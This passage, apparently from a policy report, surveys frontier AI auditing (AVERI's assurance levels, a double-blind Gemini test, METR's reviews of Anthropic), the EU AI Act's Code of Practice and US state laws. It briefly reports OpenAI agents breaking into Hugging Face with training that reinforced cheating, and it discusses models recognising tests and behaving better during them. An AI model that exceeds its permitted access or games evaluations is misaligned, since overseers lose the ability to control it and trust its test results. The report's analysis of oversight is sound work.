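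They proposed a standard form for describing a flaw and how to reproduce it, and rules of conduct for people who look for flaws. Each company would open a reporting programme that covers more than security bugs and gives legal protection to those who use it. A central body would then pass reports to every affected developer, because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often defeats those of others. In 2023, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it print personal details from its training data. The researchers told OpenAI privately and waited 90 days before publishing, whereas under the proposal other developers would also have been told.

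### Frontier AI auditing and its four levels

Outsiders with legal protection can still see only what customers see. In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a new nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, proposed audits with greater access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such an audit as a third party's rigorous checking of a developer's safety and security claims and practices, "based on deep, secure access to non-public information." Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency alone is not enough, because many relevant details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret.

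They sort audits into four "AI Assurance Levels", according to how much an auditor still has to take on trust. They also made the cost estimates, which they describe as very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What she can find | What she may miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system and some internal information, usually for a few weeks | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Capabilities that are hard to bring out; anything the company hides | $300,000–600,000 |
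| 2, moderate | Partial access to internals, company records and staff, for months | Sloppy safety work; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside her sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Full access to models, staff and decisions, over several years | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
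| 4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware, logs and premises by separate teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1, the best existing practice at the time, as a minimum for frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible with current technology. They also wanted certificates to lapse when the model or its safeguards change, since findings can go out of date within weeks. They recommended a safe harbour for testers and a public body to oversee auditors. People in the ethics community had asked for both earlier.

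The 48 authors, including Yoshua Bengio, came from METR, Apollo Research, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and a few companies. None gave an affiliation with AI Now, DAIR or Data & Society. The paper covers some harms to ordinary users, such as addiction to chatbots and encouragement of self-harm, but it covers only companies that build frontier models or significantly extend their abilities. An employer whose hiring software merely runs on someone else's model would fall outside such an audit, although employers are among the parties that bias auditors most want to examine. Brundage and colleagues say separate assessments should cover such uses.

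### AVERI's double-blind test of a Google model

Independent tests of AI models have long required either the tester or the company to take a risk. If a tester sends her questions through the company's API, the company could train its next model on them, and that model would then score well on the test without being any safer. If the company gives her the model's weights instead, it could lose its most valuable property. On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind, AVERI and their partners announced a test in which neither side had to reveal its secrets.

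*PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, from the nonprofit OpenMined, describes two tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI ran the first with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts, which tried to draw out content harmful in Singapore. Both tests used OpenMined's software and ran in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read.

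According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, each side in the test submitted its code and approved the other's. The hardware produced a signed record of the code it was running, so that neither side could swap in something else. After that, the encrypted prompts and weights entered the enclave. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers, which it then graded. Some of Google's code was secret. So that AVERI could approve this code without fully reading it, the engineers broke it into small pieces that could use only approved functions, none of which could send data out.

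AVERI agreed to go ahead without inspecting all of Google's code because some of it was too much work to convert. AVERI also had to trust Google for part of the proof, since Google's own services signed and checked the record of what was running. The model was small enough to fit on a single chip, whereas the largest models need many. Encryption slowed the computer by less than 5%, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

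*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents the method as a way to keep models from seeing test questions in advance. The pilot showed that the method works, but the public learned nothing about how safe Gemini is, because AVERI gave Google its results in confidence and the partners published no score. The method may be at least as useful to the ethics community, whose best test material is often private. For example, a housing agency could test a model on real tenants' records without showing the records to Google.

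### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has had much deeper access to Anthropic. Since October 2025, it has reviewed the company's published reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. The reviews have not all been favourable. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR replied in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

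In August Anthropic published a longer report, covering February to July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company had also found an eleven-month gap related to chemical and biological weapons in a classifier, a filter meant to catch dangerous requests.

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate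 for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that Anthropic removed nothing and that none of their conclusions changed. Akinai (2026) reported on the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun that, a few days earlier, the company had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, with office space and company computers. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's risk analysis but kept the right to remove confidential information.

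The first results of this closer access appeared on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on computing, staffing and test scores. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from automated research had been low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

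Readers could check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares what Anthropic told the public in August with what it told METR that month. The public report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." The outside reviewers disclosed this difference, but the public still has to trust their account of most of the evidence behind the estimate.

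### What test results can prove

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who became chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that capability tests do not show that a system is safe. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she starts from how engineers certify aircraft and nuclear plants. They specify where and how a system will operate, list the ways it could hurt someone there, and show that each risk is tolerably small. A general-purpose model has no such specification because its customers may use it for anything, so even a high test score doesn't show that it is safe for any particular job. A model that passes a medical exam might still recommend the wrong dose when a nurse phrases the question badly.

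Safety researchers can reply that some tests support a limited conclusion even when no use is specified. If skilled testers try hard to get a model to design a pathogen and it cannot, nobody is likely to use it for that in any setting. METR's agreement with Anthropic in October rested mostly on this reasoning. But the reasoning works only while models are too weak to do the harm, and METR had already failed to find the upper limit of Mythos 5. Once a model can do the harm, its developer has to show that its safeguards will hold, which requires the evidence Khlaaf asks for. Brundage and colleagues move some way towards her position by having auditors check safety cases, the structured arguments engineers use to show that a system is safe enough for a given use.

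Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. An AI model might do something similar without anyone intending it, because training rewards good behaviour in situations that look like tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Bias audits face the same difficulty, because a model that recognised a pair of matching applications as a test could score them equally and still treat real applicants differently.

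Auditors can respond to evaluation awareness by studying real use, intermediate versions of the model, or its internal activity, all of which require more than API access. Evaluation awareness is therefore a good reason to distrust clean results from queries alone. It is a weaker reason to distrust results that show a fault, since a model that misbehaves when it detects a test will probably not behave better outside one.

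### Who pays and who chooses

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to please it. AVERI accepts no cash from frontier AI companies or their executives, though it accepts free use of their models. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic but accepted free use of Claude. Without such income, both depend on other funders, and a few nonprofits cannot audit every large developer every year. Brundage has suggested that the industry pay into a common fund, or that companies pay for audits without choosing the auditor. He and his colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to fund audits at level 3 and above.

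Evaluators can also have non-financial ties to the companies they evaluate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators such as METR to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) responds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

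METR has reported unfavourable findings despite such ties, but this does not show what would happen if it reported something that could stop a profitable release. Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Laws that require audits would partly change this, although they may still let the company choose its auditor.

Whoever controls auditors' access largely controls what they examine. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the researchers Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk spent six days at OpenAI and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct what the agents had done. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI separately reported that training had reinforced cheating in the model responsible, but the researchers could not check this claim.

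*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of verification is premature. Cotra writes that companies' statements about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, so outsiders should investigate the important questions themselves and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other scientists could then judge the findings and whether the investigators were incompetent or too friendly to the company. The redactions in METR's November assessment show how far a company can limit what investigators publish.

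People in the ethics community also want the people a system affects, such as benefit claimants or warehouse workers, to help decide which failures count. METR's reviews of the August report covered misaligned models and automated research, and discrimination was not among the four threats Anthropic had assessed. Reviewers who start from a company's list of risks are unlikely to examine a harm the company left out.

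## The EU AI Act and its technical standards

European Union legislators have written part of the list of risks that AI companies must examine. The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most advanced models must also test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. People from both the AI safety and AI ethics communities had asked for duties like these in 2023, when negotiators were still arguing over how far the law should cover general-purpose models.

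### The April 2023 brief and its signatories

The European Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, sorted AI by use. Software for hiring, biometrics or criminal justice counted as high-risk and had to meet strict requirements. A general-purpose model had no set use, so its developer faced almost none of these requirements. National governments later favoured some duties for these developers but wanted the Commission to work out the details. The AI Now Institute, DAIR and others published *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* at this stage of the negotiations, in April 2023.

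Most of the signatories came from the ethics community. They included Janet Haven of Data & Society, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, and lead authors such as Timnit Gebru and Amba Kak. Signatories from the safety community included Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, six researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and four people from the AI governance nonprofit The Future Society. Another six worked at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which studies both kinds of harm.

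The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* summarised the brief as a call to govern general-purpose systems and hold developers liable for the harm they cause. It said the rise of ChatGPT cast doubt on whether regulating a handful of applications was enough. The summary was fair but left out most of the brief's examples, which were about hate speech, private data and unequal treatment.

Both communities feared that legislators would write a law only about chatbots. Kak and colleagues wanted a definition that also covered more ordinary software, such as statistical models that predict health risks from hospital data or allocate welfare benefits. In July 2023 the Future of Life Institute (2023) also asked negotiators to look beyond ChatGPT, but its concern was systems that can plan far ahead or act, for instance by creating dangerous chemicals. The institute praised the European Parliament's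 draft for placing most responsibility on the builders of general-purpose systems, who have the money and knowledge to comply. Both communities wanted these builders to take on much the same duties.

The final Act places duties on the builders that they cannot avoid by excluding high-risk uses in their instructions. It is hard to say how much the brief contributed, because members of every political bloc in the Parliament had already agreed that powerful general-purpose systems needed rules.

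### The two tiers of duties

The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product that uses it, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A company that makes both has duties for each.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The developer must also give information to the "downstream" companies that build products on the model. Open-source developers are exempt from some of this paperwork unless their model is in the higher tier.

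The higher tier covers models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the products that use the model. The developer must notify the Commission and evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce any systemic risks, and track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

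The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic sums a computer performs. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data would come to 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it would reach 1.2 × 10²⁵ and cross it.

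Legislators use compute only as a proxy for a model's capabilities and impact. Under *Article 51*, the European Commission can therefore also designate a model trained with less compute if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, and must update the threshold when technology makes it outdated.

People who support the Act disagree about whether the threshold is too low or too high. The experts who drafted the EU's guidance on systemic risk assumed that it would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. In July 2025 they warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to limit the duties to models truly at the frontier. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, makes the opposite complaint in *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), arguing that a model trained with a tenth of the compute could still do systemic damage if someone adapted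 it to produce manipulative content at scale. A higher threshold would let the AI Office spend more time on each of the strongest models, but it would also exempt developers whose weaker models reach millions of people.

### How the Code of Practice makes the duties checkable

An instruction to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks leaves an inspector little to check, so the Act provides for a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that describes one way to comply. The AI Office chose independent experts to write it. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who had signed the April 2023 brief, was a vice-chair of the group on governance. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters received 427 submissions before they started, 354 responses to their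 first draft and 336 to their second.

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover all general-purpose models, and its third chapter, on safety and security, covers models with systemic risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code could harm innovation in Europe.

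The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company to identify a model's systemic risks, analyse each one, and decide whether they are acceptable before it puts the model on the market. If they are not, the company must add safeguards and start again. It must also set out in advance how it will decide, usually by defining measurable levels of capability for each risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

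The company then sends the AI Office a report on the model. The report must include the results of every relevant evaluation, describe how the testers tried to bring out the model's full abilities, and provide at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each test. Officials can use it to check whether the company did what it promised, and they can ask for more examples. For its most capable models, the company must usually update the report every six months.

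The chapter also gives outside testers some of the protection that Shayne Longpre and his colleagues asked companies for in 2024. Signatories must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They may not train on the evaluators' questions without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. But each company sets the criteria for choosing evaluators and can withhold this access if it considers the model at least as safe as an earlier model that qualifies as a reference.

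The Code gives a company two days to report that its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The Code is more useful to the ethics community than the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois because it covers fundamental rights. A discriminatory decision could count as an incident in Europe even if nobody was injured, provided that it broke one of those EU laws and the company learned that its model contributed.

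Most of this information stays with the AI Office. Companies only have to publish summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The second draft had required publication with redactions. The third draft changed this, and CDT objected that the change made secrecy the default. The resulting rules meet the safety community's need for early warning to governments better than the ethics community's need for public evidence.

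### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The Code is meant to be temporary. For the longer term, the EU relies on harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A standard for hiring software might specify how to look for bias in the training data, how to measure the error rate and what records to keep.

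A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume it has met the legal duties the standard covers, but not any others. An inspector who disagrees has to show where the company or the standard falls short. Under Article 55, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a company may use another method, but it must then persuade the Commission that the method is adequate. Most companies prefer to follow the standard, so its wording matters almost as much as that of the law.

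The Code has a weaker status than a harmonised standard. The Act gives the presumption of conformity only to the standard, and lets companies rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance only until a standard appears. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) wrote in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that developers who follow the Code enjoy a "presumption of compliance", but the Code's drafters wrote that following it was not conclusive evidence of compliance. ALLAI expects that, in practice, signatories will face fewer audits and simpler requests for information than companies that refused to sign.

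### The dispute over fundamental rights

The two communities' agreement about testing came under strain when the drafters had to decide which risks companies must test for. Their first draft listed six systemic risks. The second separated the main risks, such as nuclear risks and loss of oversight, from "additional risks for consideration", such as those to fundamental rights and infrastructure. The third, published in March 2025, required companies to assess a short list of risks but made it optional to examine discrimination, privacy violations, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexual images.

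CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) reproduces a letter of protest from sixteen organisations and researchers to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Most signatories came from rights groups, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the children's charity 5Rights. The Future Society, four of whose people had signed the April 2023 brief, also signed, as did Pour Demain, a think tank that works on AI safety. The dispute therefore did not simply divide safety advocates from ethics advocates. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also wrote to Virkkunen to say they had never meant these assessments to be voluntary.

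The drafters made the change partly to make compliance easy, by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The letter's signatories replied that all but one of those frameworks failed to deal meaningfully with human rights or child sexual abuse material, and that Google's and Meta's left out bias altogether. Widespread use of a framework shows that companies can follow it, but the framework may still not cover what the law requires.

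The drafters also thought that other rules dealt better with these risks, including the AI Act's own requirements for high-risk systems, the EU's data protection law and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) found gaps in each. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company that builds a high-risk system must manage risks to fundamental rights only where it can reduce them through the system's design or by providing technical information. If the bias comes from the underlying model, redesigning the system may not remove it, and the draft did not require the model's developer to tell the company what it had done to detect bias.

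The drafters' strongest argument was a legal one, that discrimination falls outside the Act's definition of systemic risk. The Act defines such a risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and software far weaker than a frontier model can discriminate. But the same definition lists fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk can harm. CDT also argued that a widely used model can make an existing harm much worse through its reach alone. It cited research in which larger language models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against its speakers. The definition gives some support to both sides, and clearer wording could have settled the dispute.

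The final Code is a compromise. Every covered developer must assess four "specified" risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each developer must also compile a wider list of risks, and the types it must consider now include risks to fundamental rights. The examples include discrimination, privacy, sexual abuse imagery and concentration of power. But a developer may drop a risk from that list if it concludes that the risk isn't systemic, and to be systemic a risk must still, among other conditions, be specific to high-impact capabilities.

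| | Four specified risks | Discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company consider the risk? | Yes | Yes |
| Must it carry out a full analysis? | Always | Only if it judges the risk to be systemic |
| How does it decide what is acceptable? | Measurable levels of capability | The same, or other criteria if levels do not suit the risk |

Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives lower scores to job applications written in a certain dialect. If its older and smaller models do the same, the developer can argue that the problem has nothing to do with advanced capabilities and end its analysis there. That argument is much harder to make if the bias increases with model size, but the developer would have to test several of its models to find out, and the Code gives it little reason to do so.

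ALLAI nevertheless welcomed the final text, saying that it no longer treated fundamental rights as secondary. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that members had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, though model developers had also won important concessions. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the safety research group FAR.AI, called the code's lists of dangerous capabilities and tendencies "pretty state-of-the-art" and described the four specified risks as non-negotiable. Three are long-standing concerns of the safety community, and both safety and ethics advocates worry about the fourth, manipulation.

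ALLAI's main remaining objection was that companies decide for themselves how much systemic risk is acceptable. It asked what reason, other than a commercial one, could ever justify releasing a model that had shown it could help make weapons, evade human control or discriminate at scale. It regards every systemic risk as unacceptable, which taken literally would rule out almost any advanced model, since no test can bring a risk to zero. But many safety researchers share its narrower complaint that a public authority should set the limit instead of the company. ALLAI also objected that a company can skip outside evaluation if it declares its model similar to a safe one or cannot find a suitable evaluator.

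### Who should write the standards

The Code's drafters at least had to answer public comments from civil society, but harmonised standards come from private organisations, chiefly the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Their committees consist largely of people with the time and money to attend. Kak and colleagues noted in 2023 that the Act's reliance on such bodies had drawn heavy criticism. They cited a 2021 article by the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Borgesius, who argued that much of the Act's real rule-making would happen in these committees.

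Critics' main concern is that a technical specification can settle a moral question without anyone voting on it. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 400 of the men and 300 of the women are qualified. A program invites 90% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones to interview, whatever their sex. Its error rates are the same for both groups, but it invites 420 men (360 + 60) and only 340 women (270 + 70). The program would meet a standard that requires equal error rates but not one that requires equal invitation rates. To meet the second standard, the employer would have to treat equally qualified men and women differently or make the program less accurate for one group.

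The choice between these measures depends on why fewer women are qualified and on whether the employer should have to make up for it. Engineers have no special authority on either question. If the Act says only that companies must look for bias and correct it, a committee that picks one measure decides what equality means for every employer who relies on the standard. Job applicants have little chance to take part in that decision, while companies that sell hiring software can send their own experts to the committee.

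Defenders of standards reply that someone has to make these choices, and a parliament cannot debate every test and rewrite the law whenever a new kind of model appears. Without a standard, each company chooses its own measure, usually in private, and regulators argue with companies one at a time. Companies also know things about their systems that outsiders don't, and are more likely to follow a method they helped write. The EU keeps some control too, because the Commission can, as CDT pointed out, write its own rules if it thinks a standard neglects fundamental rights. But the Commission rarely has reason to intervene unless somebody notices the problem, which again requires people outside industry who can read a technical standard and see what it leaves out.

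The Code shows that inviting the public is not enough. More than a thousand people and organisations contributed, but ALLAI complained that the drafters held several closed workshops with developers in the final stages, after the last few rounds of open comment. In ALLAI's view, the Code largely formalised what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, called the Code a significant step but also objected to the closed process with industry. The drafters restored fundamental rights to the Code during the same final stage, so neither complaint shows that the companies dictated the text.

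### Audit standards boards

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a permanent body to develop and update the methods that auditors use. The body would be closer to the boards that write accounting rules than to the overseer Arnold and Toner had proposed, which would inspect AI auditors. Manheim and colleagues also look for lessons in aviation, nuclear power and medicine.

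Some argue that fixed standards for AI can do harm. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved to a much stronger underlying model and gained the ability to read and create images, so an audit standard written for its first version would soon have missed much of what it could do. Programmers also turned language models into agents that could carry out plans with several steps, which no one had foreseen in internal audits. If the law sets a numerical limit on bias and reducing bias costs money, companies also have a reason to stop just below the limit.

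The board would have auditors examine the finished product and also how a company collects data, trains models and responds to warnings from its own staff. Manheim and colleagues want both the people who benefit from a system and those it harms to help decide what auditors look for. They note that people harmed by algorithms rarely take part in writing standards. They would let auditors sign confidentiality agreements, but only if the agreements were public, so that readers would know what an auditor could not disclose.

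Their most useful answer to the democratic objection is to separate finding facts from setting limits. A financial auditor can report that a company owes more than it owns without deciding whether the company may stay in business. Similarly, an AI auditor could establish whether a developer trained its model on copyrighted books and leave legislators to decide whether that should be legal. In the hiring example, the auditor could report both the error rates and the invitation rates, and a parliament or court could decide which gap was unlawful.

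The separation can't be complete, because auditors have limited time and somebody has to choose which facts they look for. A board with industry members could make that choice to suit the industry. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge this danger, citing the capture of drug regulation. Still, a board with a public mandate and seats for affected people would make the choice easier to see and challenge than a committee whose members mostly work for the companies would. The board could also move faster than the Code, whose chairs suggested a review every two years.

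### Enforcement and the Digital Omnibus

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. According to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's AI Office can enforce them only from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models already on the market. It can demand information, investigate developers and propose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

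These powers are of little use without qualified staff. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and the whole team working on the Act to grow to 200. They also recommended higher pay and active recruitment, following the example of the UK's AI Security Institute, which had hired experts from leading AI companies even though it had no regulations to enforce.

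The rules for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission had justified the delay partly by pointing out that the harmonised standards were not ready. Legislators had left the details of the rules to standards bodies, so the law was hard to apply without the standards.

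The delay mainly affected the ethics community's priorities. Employers, banks and public authorities gained at least sixteen more months to meet the Act's requirements on biased data, human oversight and, for some of them, assessing effects on fundamental rights. The timetable did not change for the main duties that the safety community had sought for frontier models. Agent Liability EU, a website about legal responsibility for AI agents, noted that the proposed delay did not apply to those duties.

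In November 2025, more than a hundred civil society organisations and trade unions, including the network European Digital Rights, condemned the leaked plans for the Omnibus as a rollback of fundamental rights. Safety organisations had less reason of their own to fight the delay, but those that had signed the protest over the Code had reason to care about it, because the drafters had defended the Code's third draft partly by arguing that the Act's rules for high-risk systems would deal with discrimination. After the Omnibus, companies had to assess frontier models for risks involving weapons and loss of control, while the rules meant to address biased hiring software were still more than a year away.

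Rights groups did gain one thing from the same amendment, which from 2 December 2026 bans AI-generated child sexual abuse material and AI apps that make fake nude images of real people. This goes further than the 2025 letter, whose signatories had asked only that model developers assess these harms.

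## State laws on frontier AI, from SB 1047 to SB 315

State legislatures were the first in the United States to place binding duties on developers of frontier models. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In September 2025 he signed a milder bill, SB 53, the country's first law on frontier AI safety according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois followed with laws based on the same definitions. All four measures address catastrophic harm, the safety community's main concern, but they also drew support from unions, consumer groups and privacy advocates. Colorado passed a law on algorithmic discrimination, a central concern of the ethics community, but repealed it before it took effect.

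### What the four measures require

The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024); SB 53, from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025); the amended RAISE Act, from a bill printed by the New York State Senate (2026); and SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Illinois Senate passed.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
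|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training compute; also some costly fine-tuned versions | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, reasonable care, no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model | Same as SB 53, plus registration with the state | Same as SB 53, plus registration with the state |
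| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 |
| Whistleblower protection | All employees, and some contractors and advisers | Employees who work on serious risks | None | Employees who work on serious risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's compute cost, then 30%; damages also possible | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
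| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Signed 6 July 2026; starts in 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |

The compute threshold is ten times the EU's. By the usual rule of thumb for training compute, a model with a trillion parameters would cross it after training on about 17 trillion tokens. A developer whose model crosses it but that earns less than $500 million a year has lighter duties under the three enacted laws. It must report incidents, avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses.

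SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly than the later laws do. A developer would have had to report an incident such as a model acting on its own or a critical failure of controls, even if nobody was hurt, as long as it demonstrably increased the risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage. If the bill had been law in July 2026, it would have been harder for OpenAI to argue that it didn't have to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

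For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. California can now fine a developer without showing harm or such a threat, but only up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

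### The coalition behind SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, meaning they help develop it and campaign for it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) lists three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the center's lobbying arm), Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action (an economic justice group). The Future Society also supported the bill.

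Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, argued for the bill mainly on grounds of public control. In a press release from the California State Senate, she called for holding large technology companies accountable for their "unchecked power" and letting the public decide how it benefits from critical technology. In *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), she said the people deciding the safety standards for AI could fit in a minivan. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors had made a similar point about tech leaders in 2023, although Olle was campaigning for a bill about weapons and cyberattacks.

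The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also endorsed the bill. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, written by a supporter, observes that the union's letter to Newsom seemed to be mostly about AI copying actors' voices and taking their jobs, issues the bill did not address. People in the entertainment industry showed more interest in existential risk in a later open letter.

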